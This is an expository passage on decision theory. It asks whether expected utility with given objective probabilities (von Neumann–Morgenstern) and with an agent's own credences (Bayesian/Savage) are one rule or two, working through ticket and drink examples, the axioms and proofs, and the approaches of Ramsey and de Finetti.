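# Expected Utility with Objective Probabilities and with an Agent's Own Probabilities: One Decision Rule or Two?

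## The question and the terms it is stated in

Expected utility maximization is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The agent assigns each possible result a number, its *utility*, which measures how much the agent values it. For each option, the agent averages these numbers, weighting each by the probability of its result, and chooses the option with the highest average. This is the standard rule in decision theory, the study of rational choice shared by philosophers, economists and statisticians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the orthodox view as a requirement to prefer, under uncertainty, the option with the greatest expected desirability. The requirement is normative, meaning that it concerns how an agent should choose, so people who choose otherwise do not refute it.

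This kind of average uses probabilities as weights, and two common terms distinguish where those probabilities come from. In *VNM expected utility maximization*, the probabilities are given as part of the options. The term is named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the rule an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. In *Bayesian expected utility maximization*, which economists call subjective expected utility, the agent supplies the probabilities. Some people treat these as two different rules, while others treat them as one rule with two names.

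### Two tickets

Suppose an agent may take one of two free tickets with the same cash prize. The first pays if a fair wheel with 100 equal sectors stops on any sector from 1 to 60, and the second pays if it rains tomorrow.

Sixty of the wheel's hundred equal sectors win, so the wheel ticket wins the prize with probability 0.6, and anyone who knows how the wheel works can calculate this. The terms of the rain ticket don't include a probability, so an agent who wants to compare the tickets by averaging has to come up with one, perhaps from a forecast or the look of the sky. Suppose the agent arrives at 0.7.

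Decision theorists describe such a choice in terms of outcomes, states and acts. An *outcome* is a complete description of what the agent may end up with, in every respect the agent cares about. The tickets have two outcomes, the prize and nothing. A *state* is one way the world might be. The agent does not know which state is actual, and the choice does not affect it. Picking a ticket does not affect the wheel or the weather, so each possible combination of the two can serve as a state. (A ticket that paid if the agent got up before six would be harder to fit in, because holding it would give the agent a reason to get up.) An *act* is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state.

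| State | Wheel ticket | Rain ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel stops on 1–60, rain | prize | prize |
| Wheel stops on 1–60, no rain | prize | nothing |
| Wheel stops on 61–100, rain | nothing | prize |
| Wheel stops on 61–100, no rain | nothing | nothing |

Each column of the table is an act, and neither contains a probability. A *lottery* lists the probability of each outcome and leaves out the states. As a lottery, the wheel ticket is "prize with probability 0.6, nothing with probability 0.4". A ticket on sectors 41 to 100 would be a different act, because it wins on different spins, but the same lottery.

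### Chance, credence and the older division

The 0.6 and the 0.7 are different kinds of probability. A *chance* is an objective probability, one that holds whatever anyone believes. If the wheel is fair, the chance that it stops on 1–60 is 0.6, and a person who thinks the chance is 0.8 is wrong. A *credence* is an agent's own probability, its degree of belief. Two people who have seen different forecasts may have credences of 0.7 and 0.4 in rain without either having made a mistake.

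An agent can also have credences about the wheel. Someone who knows that the wheel is fair will normally have a credence of 0.6 in a win, which equals the chance. The two are still distinct quantities, since the chance would stay at 0.6 if the agent became convinced that someone had tampered with the wheel.

Economists drew a related distinction before either phrase was current. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for cases in which people can measure the probabilities, either by counting equally likely cases, as with a wheel, or by collecting statistics, as an insurer does with fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which a person has only an estimate and no class of similar cases to check it against. The wheel ticket falls under risk. The rain ticket is harder to classify, because meteorologists keep long records and may base a forecast of 70 percent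 largely on them. Whether the probability of rain tomorrow counts as measurable depends on whether tomorrow is enough like the days in those records. Current writers often use *ambiguity* for uncertainty about events whose chances are unknown.

The distinction between objective probabilities and an agent's own is not just terminological, because a person can accept averaging utilities with the first and reject it with the second. A gambler may be willing to average utilities over spins of a wheel, but deny that a degree of belief about a war or a new technology is a proper weight for an average. Bayesians reject this boundary. On their view of rational choice, an agent has, or ought to have, a credence for every state that bears on the choice, and treats all of these credences alike in the calculation.

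### The two formulas

Write L for a lottery, p(x) for the probability that L gives to outcome x, and u(x) for the utility of x. The expected utility of the lottery is

EU(L) = Σ p(x)u(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes. Let the prize have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. The wheel ticket then has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. VNM expected utility maximization is the rule of choosing the lottery for which this figure is highest.

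For acts, write f for the act, f(s) for the outcome it yields in state s, and P(s) for the agent's credence in s. The expected utility of the act is

EU(f) = Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

and this time the sum runs over the states. Bayesian expected utility maximization is the rule of choosing the act for which this second figure is highest. To apply it to the tickets, the agent needs a credence for each row of the table. If the agent thinks that the wheel and the weather have nothing to do with each other, the credences are products: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the first row, then 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The wheel ticket wins in the first two rows and gets 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6. The rain ticket wins in the first and third and gets 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.7. The agent takes the rain ticket.

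The choice of 1 and 0 for the utilities is a convention, like the choice of a zero and a unit for temperature. If winning the prize has utility 100 and winning nothing has utility 20, the wheel ticket has expected utility 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 and the rain ticket has 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so the rain ticket still ranks higher. In general, replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b, because the probabilities sum to 1, and this leaves every ranking unchanged.

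Other changes to the utilities do alter rankings, which distinguishes expected utility from a looser notion with a similar name. A wiki entry, *Utility Functions*, defines a utility function as an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent always prefers outcomes with higher numbers, which fixes only their order. If the agent can also choose a small consolation payment for certain, utilities of 1 for the prize, 0.65 for the consolation and 0 for nothing fit the agent's order of preference, and so do 1, 0.5 and 0. The first assignment ranks the sure payment above the wheel ticket and below the rain ticket, while the second ranks it below both. An average therefore needs utilities in which the sizes of the differences are meaningful, and early in the twentieth century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that anyone could infer more than an order from choices. This doubt applies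 equally to both formulas, since u plays the same role in each.

The definition of an outcome also affects the calculation. Suppose the prize is a picnic hamper for tomorrow instead of cash, worth 1 to the agent on a dry day and only 0.5 on a wet one. A complete description of what the agent cares about must then treat a hamper in the dry and a hamper in the rain as two separate outcomes. The rain ticket delivers the hamper only on wet days, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The wheel ticket has a 0.42 chance of delivering it on a wet day and a 0.18 chance on a dry one, so its expected utility is 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.39. The agent should now take the wheel ticket, although its credence in rain is still 0.7 and the rain ticket is still more likely to win.

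### From an act to a lottery

The two formulas apply to different objects, but a short step connects them. Given an act and a credence for each state, an agent can work out how probable each outcome is by adding up the credences of all the states that lead to it:

p_f(x) = the sum of P(s) over all states s in which f(s) = x.

The result is the act's *induced lottery*. For the rain ticket, with the cash prize restored, the first and third rows lead to the prize. Their credences add up to 0.7, so the induced lottery is "prize with probability 0.7, nothing with probability 0.3".

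The expected utility of an act always equals the expected utility of its induced lottery. The act's expected utility is Σ P(s)u(f(s)). All the states that lead to a given outcome x have the same utility, u(x), so their terms add up to u(x) times the sum of the agent's credences in those states. That sum of credences is p_f(x) by definition, so the act's expected utility is Σ p_f(x)u(x), which is the formula for lotteries. Both formulas give the rain ticket an expected utility of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the wheel ticket.

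The equality holds whether or not the credences are sensible. An agent with a groundless credence of 0.95 in rain gets 0.95 from either formula. If the credence is below 0.6, the wheel has the higher expected utility under both formulas, and at exactly 0.6 the agent is indifferent. But the derivation requires that a set of credences already exist and that the same utilities appear on both sides.

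Replacing an act with the lottery it induces also loses information. Suppose an agent divides tomorrow's weather more finely, with credence 0.2 in heavy rain, 0.5 in light rain and 0.3 in no rain. A ticket that pays on light rain and a ticket that pays on anything except light rain never both win, but both induce the lottery "prize with probability 0.5, nothing with probability 0.5". An agent who has kept only the lotteries cannot tell the tickets apart. This does no harm while the credences stay the same. If a new forecast raises the agent's credence in light rain to 0.6, however, the ticket that pays on light rain becomes the better one, and the agent needs the original acts to identify it.

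The reverse step, from a lottery to an act, takes more than arithmetic. To treat the wheel ticket as an act, the agent must take the hundred sectors as states and have a credence of 0.01 in each. An agent who knows that the wheel is fair has good reason to do so, but that reason depends on the principle that beliefs should match known chances, and neither formula includes this principle.

### A disagreement about the two phrases

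The question of whether there is one rule or two came up in an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, who were trying to work out what different writers assume when they speak of utility functions. One participant expected outside pressures to drive agents toward Bayesian expected utility maximization but not toward VNM expected utility maximization. Another replied that they had thought the two phrases were synonyms, and asked what the difference was.

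The first participant distinguished the two rules by their inputs. Under the VNM rule, an agent has preferences between lotteries, so it is given the probability of each outcome. Under the Bayesian rule, the agent is given only the available choices and has to work out how probable each outcome is under each choice. The second participant accepted this description but still saw one rule. On that reading, "Bayesian" means that the agent first comes up with probabilities for the outcomes of each action, and "expected utility maximization" means that it then uses them as the VNM theorem prescribes. Since the theorem assumes nothing about where probabilities come from, adding "Bayesian" only draws attention to the need to get them from somewhere.

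They later debated whether bets on a wheel can reveal an agent's other credences, whether an agent needs separate parts for believing and for choosing, and whether violating the VNM axioms exposes an agent to certain loss. They agreed about the tickets, since both thought an agent with a credence of 0.7 should choose the rain ticket. They disagreed about whether the name of a rule should cover only the averaging or also where the weights come from.

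The usual statement of the theorem partly supports both participants. *VNM Theorem*, a wiki entry last edited in 2020, defines its options, which it calls gambles or lotteries, in stages. Every outcome is a gamble, and so is every probability distribution over a finite set of gambles. The theorem then states that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms must rank them by the average of some utility function. This supports the second participant, because nothing in the construction requires the probabilities to be chances, and an agent could use its credences without breaking any condition of the theorem. But the construction also supports the first participant, because it does not produce the rain ticket. Mixing the prize and nothing in stated proportions produces the wheel ticket and every other lottery over the two. A ticket described only as "prize if it rains" is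 not among them until somebody assigns a probability to rain, and the theorem provides no way to find that probability.

The field's terminology does not settle the question. *VNM Theorem* introduces the theorem as a classic result of Bayesian decision theory, although the theorem's statement does not involve the agent's own beliefs. This classification makes sense if "Bayesian" refers to the whole practice of choosing by averages, with credences as the usual weights, but it is misleading if the word is meant to distinguish credences from chances, as it was for the first participant.

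### Five ways to be the same rule

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "same", which can refer to at least five things. Two rules may share a *formula*, meaning both assign the same number to an option given the probabilities. The VNM and Bayesian rules do, as the derivation of the induced lottery shows. Two rules may also share *inputs*, which is a stricter condition. Here the VNM and Bayesian rules appear to differ, since the VNM formula needs the 0.7 to evaluate the rain ticket, while a Bayesian agent starts from the ticket's terms and whatever it knows about the weather.

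A third comparison concerns *choices*. Two rules are the same in this sense if agents following them would make the same choice from every set of options. Agreement on a single pair of tickets does not establish this. The cases to examine are those where an agent's credence differs from a known chance and those where people treat known and unknown chances differently.

The rules might agree in every choice and still differ in their *steps of calculation*. For example, one agent may write down 0.7, compare it with 0.6 and take the rain ticket, while another may take the ticket whenever the clouds look dark enough, without forming a number. An observer might be unable to tell the two agents apart from their choices alone.

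The last respect is *justification*, the reasons an agent has for following the rule. These often take the form of a representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximizing some quantity. The axioms of the VNM theorem concern preferences between lotteries, so they take probabilities as given. A theorem that also derives the probabilities must start from preferences between acts, and so needs different axioms. A person who accepts only the VNM axioms has a reason to average utilities over the outcomes of the wheel, but does not yet have a reason to do the same for the rain.

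## Expected utility with the probabilities given

The theorem behind the VNM rule was a reply to economists who doubted that one could learn more from people's choices than their order of preference. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that probabilities make it possible to treat utility as a number. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. These preferences do not show whether coffee is closer in value to tea or to milk. To find out, one can offer the person a choice between coffee and a fifty-fifty chance of tea or milk. A person who takes the coffee values it above the halfway point between milk and tea. Changing the probability until the person is indifferent gives coffee an exact position between the two. The theorem states the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this method to work for every outcome.

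### Lotteries and axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes and relies on one operation, mixing. If L and M are lotteries and a is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture aL + (1 − a)M is the lottery in which each outcome's probability is a times its probability under L plus (1 − a) times its probability under M. One can picture a chance device that selects L with probability a and M otherwise, after which the agent plays the selected lottery. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1.

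Hu (2009), in *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective*, gives a compact modern version of the axioms. With completeness and transitivity listed separately, there are four:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, it ranks L at least as high as N.
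- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence.* For any third lottery N and any a above 0, the agent ranks aL + (1 − a)N at least as high as aM + (1 − a)N if and only if it ranks L at least as high as M.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This function is unique up to the choice of a unit and a zero point. The agent need not know about u or calculate anything, because the theorem only describes the pattern of the agent's preferences.

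Completeness requires that people can compare any two options, but von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that they may sometimes be unable to. They thought a theory without this axiom was possible, with a list of numbers in place of a single utility, but they did not develop it. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Someone who prefers coffee to milk, but would not accept even the tiniest probability of death to get coffee instead, violates it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended continuity by arguing that a small enough probability can make the influence of any outcome as weak as one likes.

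The proof relies most heavily on the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to milk and must choose between two lotteries that each give tea with probability 0.7. The first gives coffee the rest of the time and the second gives milk. Independence requires the agent to prefer the first. The usual argument is that the lotteries differ only when tea does not come up, and the agent then gets coffee from the first and milk from the second. Some authors add that an agent who violates the axiom can be exploited. People do violate it, however. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux 2019) notes that the economist Maurice Allais and others found experimental violations of expected utility maximization, but that maximization remains widely accepted as a norm when the probabilities are known.

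### How the proof works

The proof measures every outcome against the best and the worst. Let the outcomes be tea, coffee and milk, in that order of preference, and set u(tea) = 1 and u(milk) = 0. By continuity, some mixture of tea and milk is exactly as good as coffee. Suppose this mixture gives tea with probability 0.7 and milk with probability 0.3. The proof then defines u(coffee) as 0.7.

This definition requires that only one mixture of tea and milk be as good as coffee, and independence guarantees it. For example, one mixture might give tea with probability 0.75 and milk with probability 0.25, while another gives tea with probability 0.7 and milk with probability 0.3. They differ only in a probability of 0.05, which goes to tea in the first and to milk in the second. Since the agent prefers tea to milk, independence requires it to prefer the first mixture. In general, the agent prefers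 whichever mixture gives tea with higher probability, so two different mixtures cannot both be as good as coffee.

Now take two lotteries over all three drinks. The first gives tea, coffee and milk with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the second with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. It isn't obvious which is better, because the second offers more tea but also more milk. The proof makes them comparable by replacing the coffee in each with an equally good mixture of tea and milk.

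In the first lottery, coffee has probability 0.6. Replacing it adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the probability of tea and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the probability of milk. In the second, coffee has probability 0.1, so the replacement adds 0.07 to tea and 0.03 to milk.

| Lottery | Tea | Coffee | Milk | Tea after replacement | Milk after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
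| Second | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

By independence, each new lottery is exactly as good as the one it replaces. The agent prefers more tea to less, so it prefers the first new lottery to the second. By transitivity, it also prefers the first original lottery to the second.

The first lottery's expected utility is also 0.62 (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0), and the second's is 0.57. In general, if we replace each outcome x with an equally good lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise, the total probability of the best outcome is Σ p(x)u(x), which is the original lottery's expected utility. The agent therefore prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, because it is as good as a lottery over the best and worst outcomes with a higher probability of the best.

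The example also shows why only the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary. Once tea and milk have utilities, coffee's must lie 70 percent of the way from milk's to tea's. Squaring the original utilities gives tea 1, coffee 0.49 and milk 0, which keeps the drinks in the same order but breaks this condition. The first lottery then has an expected utility of 0.494 and the second 0.549. This reverses their ranking, so the agent's preferences between lotteries rule out the squared utilities.

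Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had proved too much, since earlier writers had often questioned the use of averages. They replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The 0.7 for coffee is thus based on which gambles the person accepts in exchange for coffee, so it already reflects any caution about risk that the axioms allow. It is not an independent measure of how much the person enjoys coffee.

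### Reduction and independence in the original text

The proof treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery, a step called the reduction of compound lotteries. The second lottery in the table gave coffee with probability 0.1. After the replacement, it instead gave a 0.1 probability of entering another lottery, in which tea has probability 0.7. The proof multiplied the two to get a 0.07 probability of tea by this route.

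In the original text, reduction is one of the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms for abstract "utilities", written u, v and w, with a relation u > v for preference and an operation αu + (1 − α)v for combining. One group of axioms makes the ordering complete and transitive, and another connects it with combining. The last group is an algebra of combining, and its second axiom is

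α(βu + (1 − β)v) + (1 − α)v = γu + (1 − γ)v, where γ = αβ.

If u is tea, v is milk and both α and β are 0.5, the left side describes two fair coin tosses, and the person gets tea only by winning both. The right side describes a single draw that gives tea with probability 0.25. The axiom treats these as equal. A person who enjoys suspense might prefer the two tosses, while an anxious person might prefer the single draw.

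Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw this difficulty. They asked whether a person might attach a value to gambling itself, and identified the reduction axiom as the one that comes closest to excluding this. They still found the axiom plausible, at least until economists had a more refined psychology to work with. A modern philosophy textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, lists reduction as a fifth axiom alongside the usual four. Hu's modern version doesn't need the axiom, because a mixture of two lotteries is by definition a single lottery.

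Independence does not appear among the original axioms. The closest axiom is that if v is better than u, any combination of the two is also better than u. This involves only two options, while independence concerns mixing each of two options with a third. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) credit the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash, who both published in 1950, with stating the condition. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits Marschak and, independently, Paul Samuelson in 1952.

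This raised the question of how von Neumann and Morgenstern had proved their theorem without it. Edmond Malinvaud explained this in 1952, and Fishburn and Wakker add that Norman Dalkey had made the same point in 1949 to little notice. The letters u and v each stand for a whole class of options that the agent finds equally good, not for an individual lottery. If coffee is as good as the mixture of 0.7 tea and 0.3 milk, both have the same letter, say c. Combining either one with tea in equal parts is then written the same way, 0.5c + 0.5t. The notation therefore cannot represent an agent who is indifferent between coffee and the mixture but cares which of them is combined with tea. The proof relies on this restriction when it replaces coffee with an equally good mixture, so the 1944 notation already contained an assumption that later writers debated at length.

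### What the authors wrote about probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced lotteries as combinations of events "with stated probabilities" and explained what they meant by probability in section 3.3.3, a single paragraph. They observed that many people think of probability as a subjective estimate, but rejected this view for their purposes because they planned to use probability to construct a numerical measure of an individual's utility. They wrote that the simplest course was to insist on interpreting probability as "frequency in long runs", which they considered perfectly well founded.

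They wanted to avoid the problem that a single preference can reflect both what a person values and what the person believes. Suppose a person is indifferent between a cup of coffee and the glass that the fifty-fifty device fills with tea or milk. An observer who uses the stated probability concludes that coffee has utility 0.5. But if the person suspects that the device favours tea, and has a credence of 0.6 in getting it, coffee has utility 0.6. The observer has one equation with two unknowns, the person's utility for coffee and their credence in getting tea. Long-run frequencies remove one of the unknowns, because anyone can establish them by running the device many times, without asking what the person thinks.

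A footnote to the same paragraph offers an alternative for readers who object to the frequency interpretation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that probability and preference "can be axiomatized together" and that this also leads to a satisfactory numerical utility, but they put off the discussion to another occasion. They therefore considered the subjective view a different starting point, which would require axioms for probability as well as for preference. Leonard Savage later provided such axioms, and used the VNM theorem as a step in his proof.

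This passage complicates the claim that the theorem assumes nothing about where probabilities come from, because von Neumann and Morgenstern held a position close to the view that VNM probabilities are chances. However, neither their axioms nor their proof uses frequencies or repeated trials, so a reader can replace the paragraph on frequency with a different account of probability without changing the mathematics.

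### A version built on frequencies

Hu's paper gives a version of the theorem in which frequencies do appear in the axioms. His agent has preferences between infinite sequences of outcomes, such as tea, milk, tea, milk and so on. Every outcome in a sequence must have a limiting frequency, meaning that its share of longer and longer initial stretches approaches a fixed number. A sequence in which tea's share approaches 0.7 and milk's approaches 0.3 represents the lottery with those probabilities. Hu takes the idea from Richard von Mises, who also required that the sequence be random, with no pattern that a finite rule could generate. Hu omits this requirement from his main version but reports that his theorems also hold with it.

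Hu needs an operation on sequences that corresponds to mixing lotteries, and he calls it the shuffle. It takes two sequences of outcomes and a control sequence of 0s and 1s. At each 0, the agent receives the next unused outcome from the first sequence, and at each 1, the next unused outcome from the second. For example, suppose the first sequence repeats tea, milk, the second repeats milk, tea, and the control sequence repeats 0, 1. The shuffled sequence then begins tea, milk, milk, tea, tea, milk, milk, tea. Half of it is tea, as it should be, since both original sequences are half tea.

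Instead of the next unused outcome, a simpler operation would take the one in the same position, so that the fifth outcome in the result came from the fifth place of one of the two sequences. In the same example, it would take tea alternately from the first and second sequences and produce tea forever. Hu rejects this alternative because the choice of control sequence can change the frequencies. With his own shuffle, he proves that if 0s have frequency a in the control sequence, each outcome's frequency in the result is a times its frequency in the first sequence plus (1 − a) times its frequency in the second. This is the same arithmetic as the reduction of compound lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had to assume. Hu can prove it because in his setting it is a fact about counting.

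Hu then states three axioms for preferences between sequences, modelled on the modern VNM axioms. The first requires completeness and transitivity, the second is a form of continuity, and the third is a form of independence. The first part of his translation theorem shows that an agent who satisfies the first and third axioms is indifferent between sequences with the same frequencies, so each such ranking of sequences corresponds to a ranking of lotteries. The second part shows that, under this correspondence, each axiom holds for sequences exactly when the matching VNM axiom holds for lotteries. It follows that an agent who satisfies all three axioms ranks sequences by their long-run average utility. With the utilities used earlier, a sequence that is 20 percent tea, 60 percent coffee and 20 percent milk has a long-run average of 0.62.

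The indifference to order is a strong result that depends on a strong axiom. Hu's independence axiom requires the preference to stay the same even if the agent shuffles with two different control sequences, provided that the 0s are equally frequent in both. As Hu points out, this makes every position in a sequence count equally. For example, the agent must be indifferent between tea forever and a million glasses of milk followed by tea forever, because a million glasses have a limiting frequency of zero. Hu also gives a version for finite sequences, in which early glasses of milk do count. This version needs an additional axiom, that repeating a whole sequence any number of times makes it neither better nor worse.

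Hu concludes that his theorems justify von Neumann and Morgenstern's frequency interpretation of probability, and he describes their theory as neutral between interpretations. The two claims are compatible because the first requires only that frequencies satisfy the axioms, which other kinds of probability may also satisfy. The frequency version applies to fewer cases. Like Knight's category of risk, it covers the fair wheel, but it covers the rain ticket only if tomorrow belongs to a long series of similar days.

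### Weights that are not probabilities

The theorem's mathematics is more general still, because its numbers don't have to be probabilities of any kind. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, presents mixture sets as the abstract form of sets of lotteries. A mixture set is any collection of objects with an operation that takes two of them and a weight between 0 and 1 and returns a third object from the collection. The operation must satisfy three conditions. Combining x with weight 1 and y with weight 0 gives x. The order in which one names the two objects makes no difference. And combining in two steps gives the same result as combining once with the product of the weights, as in the reduction axiom of 1944. A mixture-preserving function f assigns numbers to the objects so that

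f(ax + (1 − a)y) = af(x) + (1 − a)f(y).

In the abstract form of expected utility, some mixture-preserving function represents an agent's ranking of the objects in a mixture set if that ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies independence.

Blended drinks form a mixture set, just as lotteries do. Mixing 30 percent orange juice with 70 percent milk gives another drink, and adding more milk changes the proportions exactly as the third condition requires. The weights are shares of volume, and nothing is uncertain. If a drinker's ranking of blends satisfied the axioms, the theorem would apply, and the drinker would rank each blend by the average utility of its ingredients. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a similar comparison when they likened combining two utilities to finding the centre of gravity of two masses.

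Hardly anyone ranks drinks this way, because blends violate independence. Someone may prefer orange juice to milk and still prefer coffee with milk to coffee with orange juice, since ingredients affect each other in the cup. Lotteries avoid this problem because only one outcome occurs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended their axioms by stressing that the alternatives in a combination exclude each other and so cannot complement each other. What the numbers mean therefore affects whether an agent has a reason to accept the axioms, although it plays no part in the proof. This defence works for credences as well as for chances. If an agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain, the rain ticket will either win or lose, and the two results cannot interact.

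### What the setting assumes

The theorem thus does not specify what its probabilities mean or who supplies them. Denœux begins with acts and a probability for each state, derives the lottery that each act induces, and remarks that although authors typically assume the probabilities are objective, the argument also applies if they are subjective. He agrees on this point with the second participant in the online discussion.

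The theorem allows any probabilities, but it applies only once every option has them, and the rain ticket comes without any. Fishburn, in a survey of theories of utility and subjective probability, writes that the VNM theory "bypasses the issue" of subjective probability. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise notes that the VNM method does not settle how an agent evaluates options whose objective probabilities are unknown. Two agents might satisfy all four axioms and agree on every lottery, while one averages utilities over the weather and the other always avoids bets on it.

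The theorem also assumes that the agent accepts the probabilities as stated. The person who doubts the tea-and-milk device, for example, has a credence of 0.6 that it will deliver tea, not the stated 0.5, and is indifferent between its glass and a cup of coffee. If offered a choice between coffee and a lottery on a trusted wheel that gives tea with probability 0.55 and milk otherwise, this person takes the coffee, since 0.55 is less than 0.6. These choices are consistent given the person's own credences, but they violate the axioms when judged by the stated probabilities, because coffee then appears to be exactly as good as a 0.5 probability of tea and yet better than a 0.55 probability of tea.

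Long-run frequencies alone do not solve this problem, because the person may not know or believe the correct probability that they determine for the device. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore adds a premise when it explains the VNM method, the Probability Coordination Principle, which requires an agent's credences to match the objective probabilities it knows. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms include no such principle. Later in the same chapter, though, they assumed that everyone in their economy had complete information about the physical characteristics of the situation and could do any statistical calculation this information allowed. Such people would know how often the device delivers tea.

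Finally, the theorem treats options with the same probabilities for the same outcomes as a single option. An agent with preferences only between lotteries cannot, for example, prefer a wheel ticket on sectors 1 to 60 to one on sectors 41 to 100. Before he introduces the axioms, Denœux separately asks the reader to agree that two acts that provide the same lottery are equivalent. The assumption is still needed when an agent derives lotteries from its own credences, because the agent must still ignore everything else about the acts. When he compares the VNM independence axiom with Savage's counterpart for acts in *Savage's Independence Axiom and the Von Neumann-Morgenstern Substitution Axiom*, Borglin (1992) similarly requires the agent's preferences between acts to match its preferences between the corresponding lotteries.

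An agent who cares about the source of a win could include it in the outcomes, so that "prize won on the wheel" and "prize won through rain" count as different outcomes. The wheel ticket and the rain ticket would then be different lotteries even if they were equally likely to win, and the theorem could represent a preference between them. But completeness would require the agent to rank every lottery over the new outcomes, including one in which a spin of the wheel delivers "prize won through rain", and it is hard to say what receiving that would involve. If the outcomes remain just the prize and nothing, no ranking of lotteries can represent a preference for a 0.5 chance on the wheel over an equally probable win on the weather. Experimenters have found people with such preferences.

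## Expected utility with probabilities derived from preferences

An agent needs a credence in rain to evaluate the rain ticket. An observer can try to infer that credence from the bets the agent accepts, but those bets depend both on how likely the agent thinks the prize is and on how much the agent wants it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by using long-run frequencies. Bruno de Finetti in Italy and Frank Ramsey in Cambridge had already found ways to solve it without frequencies in the 1920s, and a complete theory appeared in 1954.

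### Probabilities from bets for money

De Finetti took the value of money as given. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains the method with a game between John and Patrick. John has a credence of 0.25 that a certain politician will win re-election. He names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if the politician wins, and Patrick then decides who buys it and who sells it. If John names $10, Patrick can buy, and John receives $10 for a ticket he considers worth $25. If John names $40, Patrick can sell, and John overpays by $15. John is indifferent between buying and selling only at $25. Dividing this price by the $100 prize gives his credence.

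The game assumes John expects Patrick to judge the election as he does. If John thought Patrick was almost certain of a win, John could name $40 and hope to sell. The game also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to John. Suppose instead that his utility is the square root of the money he has, that he owns $100, and that his credence in the win is 0.5. If he buys the ticket for $43.75, he ends up with $156.25 or $56.25, whose square roots are 12.5 and 7.5. These average 10, which is also his utility if he keeps his $100. So he will pay at most $43.75, and an observer who assumes money has constant value will conclude that his credence is 0.4375. The error shrinks as the stakes get smaller relative to his wealth.

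Gilboa (2009), in *Savage's Theorem*, describes the VNM theorem and de Finetti's as "almost completely symmetric". Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with probabilities and use them to measure utilities, while de Finetti starts with utilities and uses them to measure probabilities. The proofs also use the same piece of geometry. But an agent choosing between bets on the weather with picnic hampers as prizes may have neither probabilities nor utilities to start from.

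### Ramsey's even event

In his 1926 essay, Ramsey needed neither known chances nor a known value of money. Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility* reconstructs Ramsey's procedure, which begins with an event that the agent treats as equally likely to happen or not. Suppose an agent prefers tea to milk, but is indifferent between two bets on the next car's number plate. One bet gives tea if the number is even and milk if it is odd, and the other gives the reverse. If the agent is also indifferent when any other pair of outcomes replaces tea and milk, Ramsey assigns the event of an even plate a credence of 1/2. He called such an event "ethically neutral". The 1/2 is derived from the agent's preferences, so assigning it doesn't require knowing how often even plates pass.

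We can then use this event to measure utilities, setting tea at 1 and milk at 0. If the agent finds cocoa exactly as good as a bet that gives tea on an even plate and milk on an odd one, cocoa has utility 0.5. If apple juice is as good as a bet that gives tea on even and cocoa on odd, it has utility 0.75. With enough outcomes, the agent's preferences fix a scale as fine as we like.

The utilities in turn reveal credences in other events. Suppose the agent is indifferent between apple juice for certain and a bet that gives tea if a train arrives late and milk if it does not. The bet's expected utility is the agent's credence in a late train, so this credence must be 0.75. In general, if the agent prefers c to d and d to e, and is indifferent between d and a bet that gives c if A occurs and e otherwise, then

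P(A) = (u(d) − u(e)) / (u(c) − u(e)).

The method needs infinitely many outcomes, with arbitrarily small steps in utility between them. It also needs every suitable choice of c, d and e to give the same value for P(A). Ramsey assumed this but, as Fishburn notes, did not show how to express it as an axiom about preferences.

### Six axioms for preferences between acts

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) derives credences before utilities, the reverse of Ramsey's order. Savage starts only with an agent's preferences between acts. An *event* is a set of states, such as all the states in which it rains.

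Write f ≽ g if the agent ranks act f at least as high as act g, f ≻ g if it prefers f, and f ~ g if it is indifferent. Write fEh for the act that gives the same outcomes as f if event E occurs and the same as h otherwise. With outcomes x and y, xEy is then the bet that gives x if E occurs and y if not. An event is *null* if the outcomes that acts give in it never affect the agent's preferences. The axioms are:

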